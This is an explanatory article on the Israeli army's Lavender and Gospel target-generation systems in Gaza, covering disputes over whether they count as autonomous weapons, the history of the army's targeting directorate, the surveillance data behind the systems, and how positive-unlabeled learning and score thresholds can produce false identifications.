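# Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems and the claim that they were autonomous in all but name

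## What are Lavender and the Gospel, and what is the dispute about?

Lavender and the Gospel are computer systems that the Israeli army has used to help find targets in the Gaza Strip. Lavender deals with people, and the Gospel deals with buildings and other physical objects. Both became widely known during the war that began on 7 October 2023, when armed groups led by Hamas attacked southern Israel and the Israeli military began to bomb Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that early in the war they approved Lavender's suggestions in bulk, often after seconds of checking. The army says that the systems only help analysts sort intelligence, and that trained people identify every target and commanders authorise every strike. Some critics conclude from the officers' accounts that the systems were autonomous in all but name, because their output determined the outcome even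 though a person formally made the decision.

### One system for people, one for buildings

Lavender gives Gaza residents a numerical score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), a review of four digital tools that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. It uses machine learning, so the software works out from data which traits go with membership instead of following criteria that someone wrote down. Officers set a threshold and can mark anyone who scores above it as a target. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham made the system public in *‘Lavender’* (2024). Six intelligence officers told him that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

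The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describes Lavender differently, as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references intelligence the army already holds on members of armed groups. In the same explanation, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the army says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. The army mentions neither scores nor a threshold there, so the two sides disagree even about what Lavender is.

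The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is less contested in outline than Lavender, though outsiders know less about how it works. The IDF describes it as a tool that combines many datasets and suggests to an analyst which physical objects to examine more closely, because they are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. The army first used it in an operation in 2021. Human Rights Watch describes it more bluntly as producing lists of structures to attack, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. Including homes blurs the division between people and buildings, since a house can come up either because the Gospel listed it or because Lavender marked a man who sleeps there.

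Many accounts of Lavender and the Gospel also describe a third tool, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracks the mobile phones of people the army has already marked and alerts officers when one of them enters a particular place, often his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details.

### From intelligence to attack

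A strike that an army plans in advance goes through a series of stages. The names differ from one army to another and the stages can overlap, but the outline is roughly this:

1. Intelligence: units collect satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, informants' reports, captured documents and public material.
2. Nomination: an analyst or a piece of software puts forward a person or an object as a possible target.
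3. Verification: an analyst examines the evidence behind the nomination and judges whether the army may lawfully attack that person or object.
4. Planning: staff choose the weapon, the time and the direction of the attack, and estimate how many civilians it will kill.
5. Legal review: advisers check the target and the plan against the law of war.
6. Command decision: a commander authorises the strike or refuses it.
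7. Attack: a crew carries out the strike, or calls it off if circumstances have changed.

The IDF's published procedure fits this outline and adds some details. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's target. Officers from other professions then add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Before each strike, staff must still take feasible precautions and weigh its expected harm to civilians against its military advantage. Israeli officers call the estimate of civilian harm NAZA, which The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* traces to *nezek agavi*, Hebrew for collateral damage.

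A target passes through two kinds of human approval. An intelligence officer accepts a nomination as a target, and a commander later authorises a strike on it. The IDF stresses that these are different people. In press accounts, "approving a target" can mean either step.

Lavender and the Gospel are used at the nomination stage, where they process intelligence and suggest people or objects for an analyst to consider. Where's Daddy? is used much later, shortly before an attack, to help decide when and where to strike someone who is already a target. Planners have had software too. Human Rights Watch describes a tool that used phone locations to show how fully residents had evacuated each of 620 blocks of Gaza, and Israeli officers told journalists that this informed their choice of actions and weapons.

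Defenders of the army emphasize this placement. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whose view appears in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), call the use of such tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, with more careful work to follow. An intelligence official likewise told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that an officer must approve any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems.

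A stage can still cause harm even if it comes early in the sequence. Planners who are working out how to strike a man have less reason to ask again whether he is a fighter, because they rely on verification for that. If the verifying officer gives only cursory approval, accepting the nomination without examining the evidence behind it, a mistake by the software can pass through the later stages uncorrected.

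Both sides agree that a person was involved between Lavender's output and a strike. Abraham's sources say this person had no duty to look at the underlying intelligence and might spend 20 seconds on a name, while the IDF says its rules require an independent examination every time. Both statements could be true, since the sources are describing practice and the IDF is describing its rules.

### Why neither system is an autonomous weapon on the usual wording

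There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research arm, points out. Two influential definitions are nearly identical. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds only the US military, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines such systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human ...".

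To engage a target means to apply force to it. According to the ICRC, a person switches on an autonomous weapon, which then fires when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal that matches a general profile of a target. The user cannot know beforehand exactly who or what it will hit, or when.

A weapon can count as autonomous without sophisticated technology. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, although the US directive leaves them out of its scope. The ICRC also counts some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Lavender does not meet the ICRC's definition, though a mine with no computer in it does.

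Neither Lavender nor the Gospel meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, for two reasons. First, they don't apply force. They produce a name or a location, and somebody else sends the aircraft that drops the bomb. Second, people intervene after the software has run, when they accept the nomination as a target, authorise the strike and carry it out. Treating the software, the officers and the aircraft as one weapon system would not obviously change the result. The US directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It expressly allows such weapons to use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. Much of the critics' case starts from the fair question of whether an officer with 20 seconds to decide is selecting anything.

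Even so, prominent critics accept that the systems are not formally autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty ban on such weapons, says the Israeli tools do not qualify because a human separately makes and carries out the decision to attack. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, an article in +972 Magazine, which published Abraham's findings, likewise stresses that a chain of command directs how the army uses these systems.

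Software of this kind is usually called a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally takes. The ICRC describes such systems as "computerized tools that are designed to aid human decision-making" and leaves them outside its paper on autonomous weapons. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists them as a separate concern, because their output can be unreliable and people may rely on it too much.

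The label "autonomous" is also a poor guide to how much danger civilians face. According to the ICRC, armies today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always while an operator watches and can step in. Lavender, by contrast, deals with people who live among civilians, and whether someone is a fighter depends on facts about him that a general profile captures poorly.

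The American definition may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover both the munition and the software that selects targets and directs force. Their proposed text would remove one of the two obstacles, since a system would no longer have to be a physical weapon. The other would remain, because the software would still have to select and engage "without further intervention by a human operator", and an officer's approval, however brief, is on its face an intervention.

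### Human control and the law of war

Many people who worry about military AI therefore prefer a different standard, meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as alternatives, and criticizes writers for using these terms interchangeably although some concern technical capacity and others military policy. The US directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying how much is appropriate.

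Meaningful human control depends on how well placed a human was to decide on an attack, while the definitions of an autonomous weapon consider only whether a human acts at all between activation and attack. An officer who cannot tell why the software marked a man, and who has a queue of other names waiting, may therefore do enough to keep the system outside those definitions without exercising meaningful control.

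The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, applies whichever label fits. Human Rights Watch notes that digital tools are not weapons, but that an army which uses them in its operations must still obey the law's restrictions. Three of its rules matter here:

- Distinction: attackers must tell military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only the former.
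- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including steps to verify that the target is what they believe it to be.

In the strike sequence, verification mainly serves distinction, the collateral estimate serves proportionality, and precautions apply at every stage. The ICRC holds that all three principles require human judgement about the particular case, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack cannot delegate the judgement of its lawfulness to a machine. It says this about autonomous weapons, but the duty it describes falls on the attackers, whatever equipment they use.

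### The main public disclosures

Public knowledge of the two systems comes mostly from a handful of publications:

- November 2023: +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian online magazine, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call publish an investigation of the Gospel.
- 3 April 2024: the same two outlets publish Abraham's report on Lavender.
- 18 June 2024: the IDF publishes its explanation of both systems.
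- 10 September 2024: Human Rights Watch publishes its questions and answers.
- December 2024: The Washington Post publishes its report on the army's use of AI.
- 10 September 2026: *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, premieres at the Venice Film Festival.
- By 19 October 2026: the army issues a written reply to the film, which Kampmark (2026), in *The language of extermination*, discusses.
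- 19 October 2026: the IDF updates its explanation of June 2024.

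## How did the Israeli army come to generate targets by machine before October 2023?

The Israeli army turned to software partly because its air campaigns kept running short of targets. An air force that expects a war keeps a target bank, a stock of targets that analysts have found and officers have approved in advance, so that crews can attack from the first hour. Each strike shortens the list, and adding to it is slow. In earlier conflicts, the Israeli Air Force had hit every target it knew about within a few weeks, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the London defence think tank RUSI.

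Other air forces also run out of targets. In the American and Israeli air war against Iran in 2026, the pace settled after the tenth day at 300 to 500 targets a day. Crews needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance, but the original target list had probably run out too, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

### How earlier wars used up the bank

The Israeli army kept bombing when it ran short of targets. In the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, the air force opened with carefully planned strikes on hidden rockets and never repeated their success, according to *Israel’s Operation Protective Edge*, a 2014 analysis in The National Interest. The 2014 war in Gaza went much the same way. In the first days, Israeli aircraft hit command posts, rocket factories and concealed launchers. By the fifth day, the army's hourly updates no longer specified what kinds of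 targets it was hitting, and it gave only a daily total of "terror targets". The pace of strikes stayed high, so the army was mainly short of good targets.

The army had prepared for the 2014 war. After an eight-day campaign in 2012, it began ranking targets across Gaza by their importance to Hamas, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *A Classical Analysis of the 2014 Israel-Hamas Conflict*. Air power still could not destroy Hamas's tunnels, and ground troops went in nine days after the bombing began, according to *From Cast Lead to Protective Edge* (2017), a study by Cohen, Johnson and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND.

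Counts of the targets struck in these wars are rough, and the army does not define "target", as Breaking Defense notes in *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024). The table's 2012 total comes from Cohen and colleagues, and its 2021 total comes from Breaking Defense. For 2014, Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestinian question, gives figures for the first two days. The daily average for 2014 is an upper limit, because Breaking Defense reports it as less than half the roughly 228 targets a day that the air force struck in the first four months after October 2023.

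| Campaign | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 8 days | more than 1,500 | about 190 |
| July–August 2014 | 50 days | 223 on the first day, 326 on the second | under 114 |
| May 2021 | 11 days | about 1,500 | about 136 |

Even the 2021 total of 1,500 targets is imprecise. *Why did they bomb us* (2021), Airwars' study of civilian harm, uses that figure for declared air and artillery strikes rather than targets.

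The army first used the Gospel in the 2021 campaign, yet on these figures it struck targets more slowly than it had in 2012. Aircraft, weapons and political decisions also affect the pace of a campaign, so the comparison does not prove that the software failed to speed anything up. But it suggests that the army wanted something besides a faster start. In Ahronheim's Jerusalem Post article *The AI game changer*, a senior officer explained in 2021 that a new targeting centre was producing hundreds of new targets during the campaign, so the army would not have to stop for lack of them. Running out of targets had been one of the practical limits on how long an air campaign could usefully last, and the army now believed it had removed that limit.

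### A directorate for producing targets

Aviv Kochavi became the army's chief of staff in early 2019 and ordered the creation of a General Staff Targeting Directorate. Its new centre at the Glilot intelligence base had been running for about a month by mid-March, according to IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019). The directorate was meant to connect all the units that looked for targets and help them find targets faster, starting with Gaza. Military Intelligence would combine its data science and machine learning for this purpose for the first time. Tamir Hayman, the head of Military Intelligence, told the staff that "along with the quantity, our job is to not disappoint in quality".

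The directorate relied mostly on spying equipment the army already had. Kochavi said in November 2022 that the army had connected its existing sensors and sources to artificial intelligence and "almost didn't have to build new sensors", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. By his account, Israel was already collecting most of the information it needed but lacked the capacity to go through it.

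The army was already working with data before the directorate existed. During the 2014 war, analysts used all the data they had on rocket launches and enemy conduct to forecast the next 24 hours, one of the people involved told The Algemeiner in *Artificial Intelligence Shapes the IDF in Ways Never Imagined* (2017). According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post later reported that the Gospel had been developed in secret over about a decade and that senior officers had disagreed about the quality of the intelligence. Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, did much of the programming. Military Intelligence also set up a corps of data analysts. In *How do military data analysts assist in thwarting terror activity?* (2021), the army credits them with stopping a rocket attack in 2019 by spotting the preparations for it.

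As of May 2023, no single Israeli body oversaw military AI, according to Dolinko and Antebi's *Embracing the Organized Mess* (2023). Units started projects on their own initiative, conscripts carried skills from Unit 8200 into industry and brought others back as reservists, and formal definitions tended to follow practice. The two Israeli researchers thought this informality had helped the country move quickly, but they worried about losing the lead and recommended a national plan, a budget and proper oversight. The informality also matters for civilian safety, which they did not pursue in their summary, because the people who built and used a targeting tool did not have to satisfy a central AI authority before putting it to work.

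### Fifty targets a year, or a hundred a day

The best-known figures for the change come from Kochavi, who gave them in a June 2023 interview, five months after leaving the post (Ynetnews, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*). He said the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year. In the May 2021 operation, he said, the directorate produced 100 new targets a day once it was activated, and the army attacked half of them.

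Kochavi described the directorate as a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers, "powered by AI capabilities". Those people, working with software, produced the hundred targets a day, and his figures do not show how much of the work the software did. In the same passage he called the directorate "a machine", and writers who repeat the hundred-a-day figure often take him to mean the software.

The comparison is also between a peacetime rate and a wartime one. Fifty a year was the routine rate, while the hundred a day came in the middle of a campaign, when Hamas crews were firing rockets and giving away their positions. Without allowing for that difference, the increase is 730-fold. Seven months before the interview, Kochavi had made the much more modest claim that the army now produced in "a month or two", depending on the front, the number of targets it used to identify in a year, which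 is a six- to twelvefold increase. Ahronheim reports that the army had gathered thousands of targets in Gaza in the two years before the 2021 operation, which would be a routine rate at least 20 times Kochavi's old annual figure.

Kochavi's old figure of 50 targets a year is hard to reconcile with the earlier wars. Israel struck 223 targets on the first day of the 2014 war, about twenty months after the previous campaign. At 50 a year, analysts would have needed more than four years to find that many. Some of the targets may have been left over from earlier, and Kochavi may have been counting only one kind of target or recalling a year with unusually few. In 2025 a former senior officer gave The Jerusalem Post a similar rate for 2009, 50 to 100 new targets a year, but the newspaper describes him as an architect of the digital overhaul that Kochavi ordered, so he is hardly an independent source.

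If the army attacked only half of the new targets, as claimed, the directorate was adding to the target bank in the middle of a war, the reverse of what had happened in 2006 and 2014. The number of new targets is uncertain. A hundred a day for eleven days would make 1,100, but officers at the time spoke of hundreds. Kochavi did not say on which day the directorate reached its full rate, which could explain the difference. There is good evidence that the bank grew, but the claim that exactly half were attacked is closer to a boast than a measurement.

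### The "first AI war"

Israel fought Hamas and its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad from 10 to 21 May 2021, in what it called Operation Guardian of the Walls. Israeli officers called it the first artificial-intelligence war. Ahronheim, in *Israel’s operation against Hamas was the world’s first AI war*, named three programs that soldiers in Unit 8200 had developed:

- The Gospel generated recommendations for the research division of Military Intelligence. Soldiers there used them to produce targets, which they passed to the air force.
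- Alchemist warned troops of possible attacks, through a tablet that every unit commander in the field carried.
- Depth of Wisdom appears in the article by name only, with no account of what it did.

In this description, only the Gospel nominated targets to bomb. The legal journal *JUSTICE* lists Alchemist with forecasting and threat-alert systems and puts intelligence analysis in a separate group. The "AI war" label also covered much more than targeting. Antebi (2022), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?*, links the label to air defence, standoff weapons and many intelligence systems, and counts the interception of 90 percent of the rockets fired at populated areas among the operation's successes.

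The army said that it had combined enough data to map Hamas's underground network in detail, including the depth and thickness of the tunnels, and that its strikes had made parts of the network nearly impossible to use again. But by the autumn of 2023 Hamas had repaired the tunnels that Israel had hit and was moving fighters through them, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. The map may still have been accurate, because a bomb can fail to destroy a correctly located tunnel, and Hamas can rebuild one that is destroyed.

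It also does not protect the people living above the tunnels. Officers pointed to a strike that killed a Hamas brigade commander, Bassem Issa, in a tunnel under a high-rise building near six schools, without civilian casualties. But the army acknowledged that some civilians died when their homes collapsed after strikes on the tunnel network. The Hamas-run health ministry counted at least 243 Palestinians killed in the operation, 66 of them children and teenagers. The army said that more than 100 of the dead were fighters, while elsewhere in the same article Ahronheim puts the number of operatives killed at more than 150. She also reports that troops had received a warning of anti-tank fire before such an attack killed Omer Tabib, the only Israeli soldier to die in the fighting.

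Antebi, who is also a reserve major in the Israeli Air Force, credits the campaign with "exceptional results" against complex targets and a low rate of harm to civilians. That assessment covers the whole operation, including its pilots, weapons and warnings to residents, so it does not show how well the Gospel performed. To judge the Gospel, outsiders would need to know how many of the roughly 1,500 targets the software first suggested, how many suggestions the analysts rejected, and how many of the accepted ones proved wrong. Neither Ahronheim's two articles nor Kochavi's interview gives any of these figures. The number of rejections matters most for the dispute about autonomy, because frequent rejections would show that the analysts were making a choice. The officers also said that AI had shortened the fighting, but they did not explain how long it would otherwise have lasted.

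In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia doubts that the software was producing finished targets. It would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of data, combine them with existing records and perhaps estimate civilian deaths, which would put it far ahead of any other army's system. He thinks it more likely that the software found patterns and people then created the targets. This fits what officers said in 2021 about recommendations going to the research division. He also expects commanders to want several people to cross-check each target before a strike, and notes that this would cancel some of the time the software saved.

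### People as the bottleneck

At least one senior Israeli intelligence officer saw such checking as part of the problem. *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., argues for a machine that could process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of potential targets during a war. Abraham confirmed that its author was the man who commanded Unit 8200 in April 2024. The book describes a "human bottleneck", in which people are too slow both at locating new targets and in the "decision-making to approve the targets".

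The first half of this argument is the ordinary case for automation, which the army had already acted on in 2019, but the second half goes further. When software nominates many more targets, they queue for approval by officers. An army can clear the queue by training more officers, which preserves the check but takes more people and money. Otherwise it has to spend less time on each target or let the software do part of the judging. A directorate with hundreds of staff might well manage a hundred targets a day by adding officers, but handling thousands at once, as the author wanted, would be much harder that way.

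The passage shows that an officer who led Unit 8200 during the war, and may already have been leading it when he wrote, described human approval as a cause of delay well before Abraham's sources spoke of spending 20 seconds on a name. He may not have meant that officers should check less, since software that sets out the evidence clearly could let them decide sooner with the same checks. The passage also comes from a book written under a pen name, not from an order, so it cannot show how the unit worked in practice.

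Colonel Yoav, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, publicly described a similar approach in a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He spoke of a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people the army had already incriminated. He said it took seconds to do what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks, according to IsraelDefense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the method started from known groups, worked out who was close to their members, calculated relevant features and ranked the results. This resembles positive-unlabeled learning, in which a program learns from some known cases and many people who have not been labelled either way.

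Yoav's talk is stronger evidence of official thinking than the book because he was a serving officer speaking openly about his own unit's work. The system searched for people, unlike the Gospel, which the army describes as searching for objects. IsraelDefense does not name the system, but the description is close to what Abraham's sources later said about Lavender.

Yoav's evidence that the system worked was thin. He said that the new methods had helped to produce 200 new targets during the 2021 operation, a task that had at times taken almost a year, and he spoke of "breaking the human barrier". Two hundred is far below the total that Kochavi's daily rate implies, though Yoav may have been counting only his own unit's contribution. The successes he cited were a commander in Hamas's rocket forces and an anti-tank missile target. He also said that the unit had updated the system about 150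 times during the operation, or more than 13 times a day. At that rate, no version can have been in use for long, so the unit had little time to find out how often each one was wrong.

In these published remarks, the barrier Yoav wanted to break was slowness in finding people, and he did not repeat the book's complaint about approval. Others in Israeli defence were saying at the time that humans should stay involved. An officer known as Major M. told Ahronheim in 2021 that a person in a command room always operates the army's semi-autonomous border vehicles. Irit Idan, the head of research at the arms maker Rafael, told her that anyone who acts on a machine's decision has to "really understand why it says what it says".

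Idan said that the human role depends on the time available. A system that protects a tank from an incoming shell has a few seconds, so it must act alone. The Iron Dome air-defence system has a little longer, so a person takes part. By that reasoning, there should be plenty of time for human judgement about a target bank, since most of the buildings in it will not move or disappear overnight. The army produced targets in a hurry largely because it wanted so many of them.

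When the war began in October 2023, the directorate had several thousand targets in Gaza on file. According to Ynetnews, Military Intelligence had never simulated a full-scale war against Hamas, and the scope of the fighting caught the directorate off guard. The directorate's longest previous campaign against Hamas had lasted less than two weeks.

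## How do the systems work, as far as is known?

The Israeli army has not let outsiders examine Lavender or the Gospel, so every public account of how they work is incomplete. The army's description mainly covers the rules for using the software. Most of the technical detail comes from the officers who spoke to Abraham and from outside researchers, who have drawn inferences from a lecture, a book and some data that the army apparently put online by mistake.

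### The surveillance behind the tools

Officers told Abraham that Lavender analyses information collected through mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The IDF gives no figure but says that its tools use intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized", which suggests a smaller and more organized body of material. Noah Sylvia doubts that people could sort so much data by hand. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he argues that an army in this position would typically use machine learning first, to pick out people, vehicles and rocket launches from the raw feeds. If so, an analyst checking the sources behind a suggestion may sometimes be looking at another program's output.

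Outsiders have tried to list the systems' inputs. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist on the German site netzpolitik.org, mentions phone locations, records of who contacts whom, video footage, payments and family relationships. The two researchers rely partly on Abraham's reporting, so their list does not independently confirm it. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, adds that the army has reportedly used facial recognition on a large scale at checkpoints in Gaza, without people's knowledge or consent.

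In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day since 2022 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit reportedly used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza (Arab News, *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*). An archive of everybody's calls gives the army a history for people it had no reason to watch when they spoke, and software that scores a whole population needs that kind of history. The archive may feed Lavender, but this is still an inference. One officer's testimony is consistent with it. He told Abraham that he checked whether a marked person was a man by listening for a male voice, so he evidently had access to recordings.

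After reports in January 2025 about the army's reliance on its products, Microsoft commissioned an outside review, which it said had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. But leaked company files suggested that much of Unit 8200's sensitive data was in Dutch and Irish data centres. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a second review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's August report. The company disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry had been using. It said it had looked at its own business records and not at the ministry's content, so the decision does not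 establish what Unit 8200 did with the recordings.

Other companies' roles are less clear. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites a report that lists IBM, Amazon, Google, Palantir, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the spyware Pegasus, along with Microsoft, as providing services that facilitate Israel's actions in Gaza. These services differ widely, and being on the list does not connect a company with Lavender or the Gospel. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) describes a tool similar to ChatGPT that the army's Unit 8200 also built itself from intercepted Palestinian communications.

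An allegation emerged in 2026 that intelligence officers also broke into individual phones. In October, The Irish Times published an article about what officers had told Abraham for his documentary, under the headline *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026). The film draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One of them knew in real time, in hundreds of cases, that a family was at home, according to *‘NAZA’* (2026), an article by the two directors in +972 Magazine. He heard signs such as a man talking to his wife, a television, prayer and a crying baby, and then cleared the house for bombing. The sounds could have come from a hacked phone or a tapped call; the directors do not say which in the article. If his account is accurate, the army could sometimes find out who was in a building without estimating.

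### Lavender: from records to a score

According to the officers, Lavender's developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software found traits these people shared and searched for the same traits among everyone else. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, and people with several incriminating traits scored high.

Nobody has published the features Lavender uses. The usual examples are belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. They come from *The Human-Machine Team*, the 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200. He wrote that people would choose the features at first and that the machine would later find more on its own. Outsiders have reasonably inferred that Lavender uses these features, but the book never mentions it.

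The war may have made some of these traits useless. Changing address repeatedly was unusual in 2022, but by the end of 2023 most of Gaza's people had fled their homes. One of Abraham's sources also said that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time". A program trained on pre-war behaviour would give some of them higher scores just because they were displaced, unless somebody retrained it.

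Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggested a simpler system in Opinio Juris. Based on the army's statement that Lavender is a database producing "layers" of information, he thought it might look like a map or a diagram of connections, which the software fills with people who fit attributes an analyst has chosen. He calls this supervised classification, but that term normally means learning from labelled examples, and he describes something closer to a search with fixed criteria. His description fits the army's wording well, but it is hard to reconcile with the score that the officers described.

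The best evidence for a machine-learning program is Colonel Yoav's February 2023 lecture. Abraham obtained the slides, which show the system rating Palestinians by how closely they resemble known Hamas operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav told the audience, adding that people make the decisions in the end. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabeled learning and believes the system was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

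The dates leave some doubt about which it was. Yoav's system was in use in May 2021, while Abraham writes that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the war that began in 2023. But his sources say that officers had used Lavender as an auxiliary tool before they began to adopt its lists wholesale. Both statements would make sense if the army had given an older program a new purpose.

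The threshold is the only setting that officers describe adjusting. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the total of 37,000 marked people was a peak, and that the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Sylvia writes more generally in RUSI that a high threshold on a reliable system lowers the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could make a bombing campaign effectively indiscriminate.

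### Learning from known members only

Most programs that sort things into two classes train on examples of both. A spam filter, for instance, trains on messages that people have marked as junk and messages they have marked as genuine. An intelligence agency has files on some confirmed militants but hardly any on confirmed non-militants, because nobody investigates ordinary people just to confirm that they are harmless. Positive-unlabeled learning is a way to train a program without confirmed non-militants, using unlabeled data instead. The unlabeled data covers people whose status nobody has established, including some militants, though Human Rights Watch loosely calls it "negative".

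A simple version of the method has four steps:

1. Analysts label the confirmed militants and leave everybody else unlabelled.
2. The program works out, for each combination of traits, what share of the people who have it are on the confirmed list.
3. That share is too low as an estimate of militants, since most of them are still undiscovered. The developers therefore divide it by the fraction of all militants that they think they have already found.
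4. The program ranks everyone by the result, and someone chooses a threshold.

In symbols, P(militant | traits) = P(on the list | traits) ÷ c, where c is the fraction of militants already on the list. The formula holds only if the listed militants are typical of the rest.

An invented town has 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are fighters. Analysts have confirmed 20 of the fighters, so c, the confirmed share, is one fifth, and dividing by c means multiplying by five. One hundred people swap phones often and share a chat group with a known fighter. Another 100 make bursts of short calls at night, just after explosions. A few fighters do that, but so do ambulance crews and rescue workers.

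| Group | People | Actual fighters | Names on the list | Score | Names after adding 10 rescue workers | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone swappers | 100 | 60 | 12 | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| Night callers | 100 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With the original list and a threshold of 50, the program marks the 100 phone swappers, 40 of whom are not fighters. Lowering the threshold to 10 adds the 100 night callers, only ten of whom are fighters, so the number of people wrongly marked rises from 40 to 130.

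Suppose someone counts rescue workers as operatives, because Hamas runs the government that employs them, and adds ten of them to the list. All ten are night callers, so the night callers' score rises from 10 to 60. At the old threshold of 50, the program again marks 200 people, 130 of them wrongly. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 10, although the threshold and the behavior of people in the town have not changed.

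One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, described a mistake of this sort. He said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, in the training data. He warned that this would make Lavender more likely to pick out other people with "a civilian communication profile". This is one person's account, but training a system on such data would have the effect he describes.

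Checking a sample of the results might not expose the problem, because a reviewer who shares the broad definition will count a rescue worker marked by the system as a success. The 90 percent accuracy that officers cite was for "affiliation with Hamas", a looser standard than membership of its armed wing.

The assumption that the listed militants are typical may also have been wrong. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. If so, commanders and others who had already attracted attention would have been overrepresented among the known cases, while the army wanted Lavender mainly to find the rank and file. A junior fighter's calls, travel and contacts may well resemble his neighbours' more than a brigade commander's. Nobody could have known c with much confidence either, and a wrong value makes every score too high or too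 low.

### The Gospel: suggesting buildings

The army describes the Gospel in more detail than it does Lavender. It says the tool combines datasets and suggests an object, and the analyst must then examine the basis of that suggestion, using the sources behind it and any other relevant ones. This implies that the analyst can see at least some of the sources behind the suggestion. Human Rights Watch points out that machine-learning systems do not normally show how they reached a result. Both could be true if the Gospel displays the reports connected with a building without showing how much each one contributed to the suggestion.

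Officers' testimony adds little about how the systems work. Kozlovski (2024), in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, quotes one of Abraham's earlier sources as saying that the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, which describes the volume but not the method. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the Gospel looks for tunnels, family homes and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military decision-support systems, adds bridges and power installations to this list.

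Researchers have made different guesses about what happens inside:

- Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabeled learning as well. It would then compare buildings with ones that the army already considers military.
- Rehak describes it as a system that classifies buildings by use, from homes and businesses to military sites.
- Elliott thinks that it gathers reports about a particular militant and notices when the same location keeps coming up.

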